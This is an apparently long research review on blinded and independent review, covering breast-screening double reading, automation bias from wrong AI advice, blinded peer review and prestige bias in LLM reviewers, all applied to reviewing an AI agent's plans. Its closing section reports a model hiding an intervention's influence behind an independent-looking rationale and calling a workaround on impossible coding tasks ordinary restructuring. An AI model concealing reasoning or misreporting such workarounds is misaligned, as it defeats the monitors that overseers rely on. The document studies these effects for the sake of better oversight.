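In most experiments so far, researchers planted the errors and made them common. Breast screening provides evidence from real cases, where errors are rare and later events often show who was right. Trained readers, mostly radiologists, examine mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) from women who usually have no symptoms, and fewer than one woman in 100 turns out to have cancer. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two people examine each woman's images. Some let the second reader see the first reader's opinion, and others hide it.

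### How double reading works

A reader either clears the woman until her next routine screening or asks to recall her for further tests. If the two readers disagree, some programmes recall the woman. In others, the readers discuss the case or it goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a panel decides.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Programmes count these cancers to estimate sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, which is 1 minus the miss rate. The estimate is a little low, because some interval cancers weren't there to see at the time of screening. In plan review terms, a recall is a rejection, and recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm.

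The word "independent" is confusing here. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) and *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) use it for a second reader who is not blinded to the first opinion. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes English readers as working independently, although most of the second readers could see the first opinion. "Not blinded" is also vague, because Duijm and colleagues' second readers could see the first opinion but tried not to look before deciding.

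A second reader finds cancers that the first one missed. Coolen and colleagues followed 99,013 mammograms from the southern Netherlands. Two readers read each one blind, and a woman was recalled if either reader asked for it. First readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not.

Discussion can avoid many of those extra false alarms. *Screening mammography* (von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues, 2018) compared the verdicts of individual readers in the Copenhagen region with what each pair decided after discussing their disagreements. The first readers caught 65.6% of the cancers, the second readers 61.6%, and the pairs 72.0%. The pairs raised no more false alarms than the second readers alone.

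### Blinding when every disagreement leads to a recall

The best comparison of blinded and unblinded reading comes from the same part of the Netherlands. Between 2009 and 2011 the programme alternated between the two methods each month, covering 87,487 mammograms, and recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Programme sensitivity was 83% with blinding and 76% without it.

Blinding also led to more unnecessary tests. For every 1,000 women, it added about four recalls and, for each of two kinds of needle biopsy, about 1.2 biopsies that found no cancer.

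Under this rule, a second reader can change the outcome only by recalling a woman whom the first reader cleared. If the first readers worked equally well in blinded and unblinded months, the lower sensitivity without blinding means that second readers tended to agree when they saw that the first reader had cleared a woman. This kind of conformity is the main worry in plan review, where the proposer always favours going ahead.

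Researchers later studied how arbitration would have affected most of the same cases. For each disagreement, a third radiologist decided retrospectively whether to recall.

| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recalls on which the readers had disagreed | 57% | 29% |
| Recall rate, every disagreement recalled | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Sensitivity, every disagreement recalled | 83% | 76% |
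| Recall rate with arbitration | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Sensitivity with arbitration | 76% | 73% |

Blinded readers disagreed far more often, and how useful their disagreements were depended on who settled them. Arbitration removed about a third of the blinded recalls but lowered sensitivity by seven points. Even so, blinded reading with arbitration had the same sensitivity as unblinded reading without it (76%) and recalled fewer women (2.2% against 2.8%). The two arbitrated methods differed in sensitivity by only three points, and the researchers did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

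### Blinding with arbitration in England

Cooper and colleagues studied the English programme, which sends disagreements to arbitration. Their data cover 1,119,191 women at 43 screening centres between 2012 and 2014. For 34% of the women, the screening software masked the first reader's opinion by showing only the word "Entered".

When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 69.8% of the time if blinded and 74.7% if not. These figures are model estimates adjusted for the woman's age and for differences between readers and centres. When the first reader cleared her, the second reader recalled her 2.33% of the time if blinded and 2.32% if not. So the English readers seem to have followed decisions to recall but not decisions to clear, whereas the Dutch results suggest the opposite.

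Copying a recall matters because it bypasses arbitration. If both readers want to recall a woman, most centres recall her without a third opinion.

| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's recall rate | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Second reader's recall rate | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Recall rate after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
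| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Sensitivity, counting interval cancers over three years | 82.4% | 82.6% |

When second readers did not see the first opinion, the programme recalled about two fewer women in every 1,000, and a larger share of the recalled women had cancer. Cancer detection did not clearly change.

The first row of the table is a reason for caution. First readers give their opinion first, so they can't be copying anyone, yet they too recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded. Their gap was 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.45 for second readers. The centres that used blinding may have had more experienced readers or served different women. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that first readers may behave differently when they expect a colleague to see their opinion.

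In the six centres that used both methods, the recall rate was also lower with blinding. This makes differences between centres a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out differences between readers. The first reader chose whether to mask the opinion and the second reader could change the setting, so careful readers may have chosen blinding more often.

The bypass also cannot easily explain the whole drop in recalls. Unblinded second readers disagreed with 33.0% of first readers' recalls, and blinded ones with 38.6%. Blinded reading therefore sends about three more women per 1,000 to arbitration, and the arbiters would have had to clear two of those three to account for the drop.

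### An estimate of conformity

These figures give a value for *c*, the probability of conforming in the model introduced with the case for blind review. If an unblinded second reader adopts the recall with probability *c* and otherwise judges as a blinded reader would, then 0.747 = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.698, and so

$$c = \frac{0.747 - 0.698}{1 - 0.698} \approx 0.16$$

The raw disagreement rates for all the women give a *c* of 0.15. Combining the extremes of the two model figures' margins of error gives a range of about 0.06 to 0.26. The same calculation for clear verdicts gives a *c* close to zero.

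The estimate assumes that blinded and unblinded readers would have judged equally well alone and faced equally difficult cases, which the confounding makes doubtful. A general inclination to recall more women probably does not explain the result, because unblinded second readers did not recall more of the women whom the first reader had cleared. The estimate also averages over everyone who could see the first opinion, including any who never looked, so readers who did look may have conformed more than it suggests.

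Scottish data suggest that how far second readers conform depends on the first reader's relative experience. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 cases from a service where second readers start blind but may choose to see the first opinion. They agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less. Agreement between the readers was not significantly linked to cancer detection. But the study covered only 11 readers and did not count interval cancers, and the records did not show which second readers had looked at the first opinion.

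De Vries and colleagues suggest having newly qualified staff read second and see the first opinion, so that they can learn from it. The Copenhagen programme normally has juniors read first. That order fits a suggestion from the theory of informational cascades that the least accurate judge should go first.

### Radiologists given wrong AI advice

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three roles for AI in screening: replacing one of the two readers, sorting mammograms by risk, and advising a radiologist who has not yet decided. The AI has the most opportunity to sway the human in the advisory role.

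Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
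|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| 5 very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The gaps are very large, but they don't measure the effect of the advice. The reported analysis compares cases with right and wrong suggestions and includes no unaided readings, so some of the gap could arise because the cases with wrong suggestions were harder. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated and its errors were frequent, so the figures can't be applied to ordinary practice.

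Explanations did not significantly help in a larger follow-up. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists rate 15 mammograms with AI suggestions that were wrong for 27% of the breasts. Accuracy was 78% with right suggestions and 28% with wrong ones. Some radiologists could also open a heatmap, which colours the areas of the image that supposedly drove the suggestion, and some could see how much features such as the shape of a mass had contributed to it. Neither explanation made a significant difference, nor did videos praising AI or warning about its limits.

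A 2026 experiment led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane found that heatmaps made radiologists less likely to follow wrong AI advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms unaided, then with an AI's recommendation, then with the recommendation and a heatmap. The researchers had shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. Readers followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before judging, and switched to it in 33.9% of cases when they had recorded their own verdict first. With heatmaps, both rates fell to about 17%.

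This is discouraging for staged disclosure. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because a reader who saw the advice first might have chosen the wrong category anyway, whereas the other rate counts readers who abandoned a correct verdict. A fair comparison would probably favour staging even less. With only six readers, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane nevertheless tells trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's.

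The heatmap session came last, so practice with the same images may explain some of the improvement seen with heatmaps. If the researchers changed only the category, it could also contradict the heatmap, making the error easier to notice than a real AI's mistake might be. Pesapane himself cautions that a heatmap shows where the AI looked but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

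An AI can mislead a reader by failing to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the English screening programme, who read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on the images slightly less often.

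The AI's false marks did not do similar damage. For 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, readers gave the all-clear 39% of the time with its help and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI's marks had suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

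A person can read the evidence correctly and still follow an AI's wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports an experiment in which trainee radiologists received wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's care to follow the wrong estimate. Some language-model judges also deferred to a supposed expert after reaching the right conclusion.

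### Trials in working programmes

The laboratory experiments focus on the AI's mistakes. Three large trials measured the effects of using AI in real screening programmes, where most of its advice is sound.

| Trial | When the radiologist saw the AI's opinion | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden, 55,581 women | After judging, when discussing flagged cases | 261 by one radiologist and the AI, 250 by two radiologists | 4% fewer with the AI |
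| PRAIM, Germany, 463,094 women | A "normal" label before judging, an alert afterwards | 6.7 per 1,000 with AI, 5.7 without | 37.4 per 1,000 with AI, 38.3 without |
| MASAI, Sweden, about 106,000 women | While judging | 6.4 per 1,000 with AI, 5.0 without | 2.1% with AI, 1.9% without |

ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to blind review. Two radiologists and the AI judged every mammogram separately, and radiologists then discussed any that at least one of the three had flagged.

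The PRAIM study used a form of staged disclosure. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram the AI considered highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again, and these alerts led to about 200 cancer diagnoses. But radiologists chose for each woman whether to use the AI, so the women screened with and without it may have differed in ways the analysis could not adjust for.

MASAI randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and any marks the AI had made. In the final results, published in 2026, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

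None of these trials compared radiologists who saw the AI's opinion with radiologists who used the same AI blind, so they don't show whether hiding it would have worked better. They do show that visible advice can help overall even if it harms judgement on the cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose an AI marks 80% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity on the other 20% falls by 32 points, as it did in Taib and colleagues' study. That would lower overall sensitivity by 6.4 points, but a gain of 8 points on the marked cancers would offset the loss.

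### What carries over to plan review

Both readers in breast screening look at the same image, so hiding the first opinion removes nothing the second reader needs, and it takes almost no effort. A reviewer who isn't shown the reasons for a plan, however, may miss facts as well as the argument. The first reader also gives a verdict without arguing for it, so the estimate of 0.16 describes how far one professional follows another's bare verdict. It is a poor guide to how much a written rationale would influence a reviewer.

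A proposer's "go ahead" corresponds to clearing a woman, not to recalling her, and the evidence on how second readers respond to an all-clear is mixed. English second readers seem to have ignored all-clears, Dutch ones probably followed some of them, and Taib and colleagues' readers missed more cancers when the AI marked nothing. One possible reason for the English result is that first readers clear about 95% of women, so an all-clear gives little information about a particular case. Knowing only that a proposer has submitted a plan may be just as uninformative. A claim such as "I have verified the backup" is about one particular plan, so it could do more harm by swaying the reviewer.

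Rules for settling disagreements carry over better, because they don't depend on what the reviewers are looking at. Suppose that all the reviewers, like the lenient one from earlier, miss 30% of bad plans and reject 10% of good ones, and that they make their errors independently.

| Arrangement | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| Two blind reviewers, either of whom can stop the plan | 9% | 19% |
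| The same, but the second adopts an approval with probability 0.16 | 12% | 18% |
| Two blind reviewers, with a third deciding when they disagree | 22% | 3% |

Letting either reviewer stop the plan makes sense when it would delete something that has no backup, while arbitration makes sense for changes that are easy to undo. AI reviewers would do worse if their errors overlapped.

Screening programmes also learn about both kinds of error. Further tests on recalled women reveal the false alarms, and interval cancers reveal many of the misses. A designer of plan review could do the same by checking a month after every approved deletion whether it broke anything, and by running a sample of the rejected deletions on a copy of the server to see whether they would have been safe.

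## Peer review: hiding the author's identity and hiding the results

Screening programmes that blind the second reader hide a colleague's verdict, while scientific journals and conferences more often hide who did the work. They ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it. In double-blind review, the journal or conference hides the authors' and reviewers' names from each other. In single-blind review, it hides only the reviewers' names.

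A double-blind reviewer still reads everything the authors have written in favour of their work. For the disk-space plan, the reviewer would read "I have verified the backup" without knowing which model wrote it. Evidence that double-blind review works therefore supports hiding the proposer's identity, but doesn't directly show whether to hide the rationale.

### Trials that hid or showed the author

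*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly split the reviewers into two groups and showed only one group the authors' names and affiliations. Two reviewers from each group reviewed each of 500 papers. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of each paper's quality, then estimated how much the authors' status changed the odds of a positive review from reviewers who knew who the authors were.

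| The paper had an author who was | Odds of a positive review multiplied by | Chance of a positive review, if otherwise 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Famous in the field | 1.63 | 41% |
| At a top-50 university | 1.58 | 40% |
| At Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 47% |

The two groups gave almost the same average score, so seeing the names changed which papers reviewers approved without making reviewers more lenient overall.

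These estimates are probably somewhat too high. Two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38), so their scores are a rough measure of quality. If famous authors write better papers on average, some of that difference would look like an effect of fame. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names favoured top universities and companies, so the two groups reviewed under slightly different conditions. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) examines both the statistical test and the design, and reports that the conference switched fully to double-blind review from 2018.

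After the reviewers had submitted their scores, the organisers showed everyone the authors' names for the final discussion. The reviewers who had been blind changed 41 scores and the others changed 32, a difference that could easily be chance. Learning the names seems to have had little effect on reviewers who had already scored the papers, which is mildly encouraging for staged disclosure.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided having to measure quality by giving every reviewer the same paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A finance journal invited about 3,300 people to review it. The cleanest comparison is among 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author and who then received the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

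| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the conclusions as better supported by the data, which they could have judged from the paper alone. Nobody knows whether the paper deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show which group was most accurate. Still, the same manuscript can't deserve both a 23% and a 65% rejection rate. The experiment used only one paper and an extreme contrast in fame, and ordinary differences between authors should matter less.

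The effect also depended on who agreed to review. In another condition, the invitation itself named Inoua, and the people who accepted it gave milder reviews. Inoua still did worse than with full anonymity, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The largest of the three trials took place at the journal *Functional Ecology* between 2019 and 2022. Authors submitted anonymised papers, and the journal added the names back to a random half. It sent 1,432 of the 3,739 submissions to reviewers. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2022) reports that papers whose first authors lived in richer or more English-proficient countries did much better than others, but only when reviewers knew who the authors were. Fox (2023), in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*, explains that the names raised the scores of authors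 from richer countries without lowering anyone else's. Blinding therefore made reviewers stricter on average, and it also made them slightly easier to recruit.

### Weak effects and leaky barriers

Status cues do not always affect reviewers' judgements. In the *Functional Ecology* trial, blinding made no difference to how women fared relative to men. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists from six disciplines to rate abstracts. They varied the prestige of the author's country and university and found little bias from either. In an older trial that Tomkins and colleagues summarise, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at an economics journal to review with the author's identity hidden or visible. Authors from top and bottom institutions fared about the same either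 way, while those from the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were. *The present and future of peer review* describes such biases as highly sensitive to context.

The trials show that names influence verdicts, but not that hiding names improves verdicts. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) provides some evidence that it does. It examined 5,027 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that switched to double-blind review in 2018. Papers rejected under the old system later received more citations than papers rejected under the new one, which suggests that blind reviewers were better at spotting weak work. But the comparison spans different years, so other changes at the conference could explain the difference.

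Reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper. In the *Functional Ecology* trial, about 60% of the blinded reviewers said they knew or suspected the authors' identity, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right. Even so, the advantage of authors from richer countries disappeared when names were hidden. Hiding names can apparently help even when reviewers guess them, perhaps because a suspicion influences people less than a name on the title page.

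Blinding reviewers also doesn't prevent bias in people who aren't blinded. Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024), in *Editors are biased too*, reanalysed the trial's data and found that, among papers with high scores, editors were more likely to invite revisions when the first author was a man from a very rich country. In plan review, the person who makes the final decision after reading the reviewer's verdict could similarly reintroduce the bias that blinding was meant to remove.

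Some journals let authors choose whether to be anonymous. Fox expects this to achieve little, because the authors who benefit from being known are the least likely to choose anonymity. Similarly, a proposer shouldn't decide what the reviewer learns about it.

### Prestige and AI reviewers

Language models that review papers respond to the authors' status, just as AI code reviewers respond to a programmer's seniority. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, each under the names of highly ranked and lower-ranked universities. All nine favoured the highly ranked universities, though usually the rating did not change. On papers the conference had rejected, for example, GPT-4o mini gave the same score in 77% of comparisons, favoured the higher-ranked university in 16% and favoured the lower-ranked one in 7%.

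The final scores may hide some of the preference. A model assigns a probability to every possible rating before it outputs one, and the researchers used these probabilities to calculate an average rating. By that measure, the small model Ministral 8B favoured the stronger university in 69% of comparisons on accepted papers and the weaker one in 27%, although its final ratings differed in only about 6% of them. Some of the models' written comments mentioned the affiliation. One described an author's place at Carnegie Mellon as a good sign, and another included a concern that the University of Lagos might lack resources.

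*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) compared ratings of 330 economics papers when they carried prominent names, invented names, various universities or no identity. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Prestige over merit* that the models rated the same papers higher when they appeared to come from elite institutions or leading male economists.

Howell and colleagues found much smaller effects in their own experiment. They had GPT-4o mini review ten papers already published in a leading journal, with invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or two little-known state universities nearby. Papers attributed to the less prestigious universities scored about 1% lower when the model acted as an editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as a reviewer. The reviewer's rejection rate rose only from 6.7% to 7.2%, and that result was statistically fragile. These were strong papers, though,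 and a small difference in score matters most for papers close to the acceptance threshold.

In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models 600 submissions to ICLR 2026, each with a line describing the author as little known, mid-career or famous. Four of the five still rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on a ten-point scale when the author was described as famous rather than little known. The difference for Claude Opus 5 was 0.5.

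For the same conference, the researchers compared human reviewers' ratings of papers that had appeared online before the review with their ratings of papers that had not. Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions in both groups, and slightly more steeply for the papers already online, whose authors a reviewer could look up. The extra rise was at most 0.2 points between the least and most prestigious institutions. The models were told that the author had "over 100,000 citations", whereas a human reviewer would have had to find the preprint and recognise the name, so the small difference doesn't show that AI reviewers are more biased than people.

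Howell and colleagues recommend strict blinding rather than telling the model to be fair, since earlier work found such instructions unreliable. A designer can also blind a model more thoroughly than a human reviewer, because the model sees only the text it receives. Even so, GPT-4o mini at first correctly identified who had written six of the ten papers. The papers were published after its training data ended, but earlier drafts and press coverage had appeared before then. The researchers had to reword the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised the papers.

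In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), one person wrote all the texts, and changing only the label in the filename was enough to shift the judges' ratings, though not always in the same direction. A designer who wants to hide the proposer's identity would therefore need to remove it from file paths, signatures and comments as well as from the request. The proposer's writing style would remain, and language models tend to favour their own.

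### Do reviewers anchor on their first score?

In the staged protocol for plan review, the reviewer records a verdict before it sees all the evidence. Staging could do harm if reviewers then cling to that verdict. The same concern applies to computer science conferences, where reviewers may revise a paper's score after reading the authors' reply but seldom do.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 108 computer science researchers, most of them PhD students. All reviewed the same invented paper, whose main result appeared in an animated graph. For half of them, the animation was frozen on its first frame, which showed a much weaker result. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their scores. Because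 the fault seemed to be in the website, reviewers had no reason to hold it against the paper's authors.

| | Frozen graph, first score | Frozen graph, revised score | Working graph from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation of the evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen the working graph from the start, so the trial found no evidence of anchoring.

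This is weak reassurance about the overall score. Liu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 0.25 points, but scores varied more than they had expected. With the spread they observed, the standard formula shows that a difference would have to be about 0.7 points for 54 people per group to detect it four times out of five. The frozen graph had lowered the overall score by only 0.5 points, so the trial could easily have missed anchoring even if nobody had revised their overall score. The evaluation score is better evidence because it recovered fully, and its confidence interval excludes a gap as large as the one before the correction.

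This fits the second stage of the protocol, where the reviewer receives objective evidence such as the result of a restore test. It is less informative about people who must defend a first verdict in front of colleagues, because participants revised their scores privately. Liu and colleagues suggest that this social pressure might cause anchoring at real conferences.

### Registered reports

Journals can also hide a study's results from reviewers by having the study reviewed before the results exist. *Registered reports in forensic science* describes this format, called a registered report. Researchers submit their theory, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data or look at existing data. Reviewers judge whether the methods can answer the question. If the plan passes, the journal commits to publishing the finished paper whatever the results, provided the researchers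 follow the plan. *Practical routes to preregistration* says that later changes can only be minor and need an editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) report in *Registered reports* that a parapsychology journal had tried a prototype in the 1970s.

Journals want this commitment because reviewers and editors prefer positive results. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones.

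In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers. The main hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The lower figure is far more believable, because a rate of 96% would require researchers to be right almost every time and to run studies large enough to show it. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons, which included studies that had only a plan published in advance, without a journal's commitment to publish the results. The gaps were smaller, at 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%.

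Registered reports also seem to be good research. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* summarises a 2021 study by Courtney Soderberg and colleagues in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher on rigour and no lower on any of the 19 criteria, including novelty.

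None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to a format. Careful researchers may prefer registered reports, and researchers may use them for hypotheses they expect to fail. The studies also can't separate the effect of better review from that of the promise to publish, which removes the reason to make results look positive.

Registered reports are still the closest precedent for judging a plan on its merits, and their reviewers read the rationale. They could hardly judge a plan without it, because a sample of 40 people may be enough for one question and far too small for another. But none of these comparisons had reviewers judge a plan without the rationale, so they don't measure how much it helps.

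The rationale in a registered report also differs from a proposer's because the researchers haven't done the work yet, so they have little opportunity to make claims like "I have verified the backup". They mostly describe what they will do, and the journal can compare the finished paper with the plan. A designer could ask for the same kind of rationale from the agent that proposes to delete the table. The agent would write "I will restore a sample first and stop if the restore fails", and the approval would cover only those steps, so any change would need a new review.

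## How much context an AI reviewer needs

Every reviewer in the studies of registered reports had the rationale, but experimenters can easily compare AI reviewers with and without it. More context helped the reviewers in some recent experiments and hurt them in others. The effect seems to depend more on who chose the context than on how much there was.

### The history of the work

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested how much a reviewer should know about how the work was produced. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each of these 30 artefacts contained five planted errors, 150 in all, such as a business-day calculator that counted Saturdays. The same model then reviewed every artefact under four conditions, three times each.

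These reviewers listed faults instead of approving or rejecting, so Song scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of reported faults that are real. Recall (R) is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports, or 1 minus the miss rate.

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A reviewer who correctly reports one of ten faults and nothing else has 100% precision and 10% recall, but an F1 of only 18%. Unlike J, F1 depends on how common the faults are, so scores from different experiments aren't comparable.

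| What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full production history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The full history and its own first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| The original request and the artefact, in a fresh session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The artefact alone, in a fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The first version of the paper claimed that reviewing the artefact alone beat a single review in the same session, a second review in the same session, and a fresh reviewer who also had the request. The revised version withdraws all of these claims except the one about a second same-session review.

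Song withdrew them after checking the records. In one of the three runs of the single same-session review, 92% of the reported faults appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced these faults, so excluded the run. The remaining gaps of 1.5 and 4.8 points could be due to chance (p = 0.26 and p = 0.057). Reviewing the artefact alone also came first in only one of its three runs.

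The surviving result also has a weakness. The same-session reviewers wrote in Korean and the fresh ones in English, but the scoring program compared every report with Korean descriptions of the errors. The language difference could have favoured either group.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of rationales, because the production history mixes the request, the drafts and the reasoning. It also provides little evidence about whether a reviewer needs the request. A reviewer can see that a business-day calculator shouldn't count Saturdays, whatever the requester wrote, but can't tell from a command that deletes a table whether the requester wanted it deleted.

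### Anchoring on an earlier judgement

The reviewers that did worst in Song's experiment could see their own first review, and a reviewer's earlier judgements can mislead it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They then had AI meta-reviewers judge the same criticisms, covering all those about one paper in a single conversation.

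Some of the comments filed with a paper on a silicon light source seemed to concern a different paper, on biosensors. The meta-reviewer decided that the person who wrote them had reviewed the wrong paper, and it dismissed that person's later comments on the same grounds. These included comments about the light source's heat sinking and measurement temperatures, which the scientists had rated correct. On another paper, it called three similar worries about replication significant, in nearly identical words, although the scientists consistently thought them marginal.

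Kim and colleagues suggest judging each criticism separately or resetting the model between criticisms. Their evidence comes from cases in an error analysis, so it doesn't show how much a reset would improve accuracy. A designer of plan review can still apply the remedy easily by starting a new conversation for each plan instead of sending one reviewer the whole day's plans.

### The same material, a different model

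A fresh session changes what the reviewer has read but not what it learned in training. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) gave different reviewer models the same material. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and each reviewer saw the problem and the last part of the solution. If the reviewer rejected the solution, Gemini read the criticism and revised its answer once.

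| Reviewer | Wrong solutions approved | Correct solutions rejected | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 15% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another developer | 44% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model | 96% | 0% | 52% |

The reviewer from another model family raised accuracy by 12 points. Self-review raised it by 6 points, which could be chance, and so could the difference between the two reviewers (p = 0.238). The study included only one capable outside model, so it is hard to tell how much of that model's gain came from its different training and how much from its ability.

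Final accuracy is also a poor guide to which reviewer should check a deletion. By the formula given earlier, J is 0.51 for self-review and 0.54 for the outside model, so the two differ mainly in strictness. The outside model approved 21 of the 48 wrong solutions, and the self-reviewer approved only seven. Self-review did little to improve the final answers, mainly because Gemini corrected only nine of the 41 wrong solutions it had rejected and turned 23 of the others into different wrong answers. If every rejected plan were blocked, the self-reviewer might be the better choice when mistakes are permanent, although it would also block a third of the good plans. The outside model may be less lenient than it looks, because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and Tanveer counted those as approvals.

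### What private reasoning adds

A designer can also give an AI reviewer something no human reviewer gets: the model's chain of thought, which is the text it wrote while working out what to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of how useful this text is, using an evaluation suite from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025). One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what happened, such as whether a planted hint influenced the first model's answer or whether that model cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

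The score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that could read only actions and outputs, as Guan and colleagues had also found. The monitors with access to the reasoning generally did even better when the model wrote more.

The advantage of seeing a model's reasoning may be shrinking. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, revealed less in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. A monitor that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but a monitor that saw everything did worse. On some health questions, the experimenters' intervention changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the intervention. On coding tasks that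 were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly said that it was bypassing a constraint.

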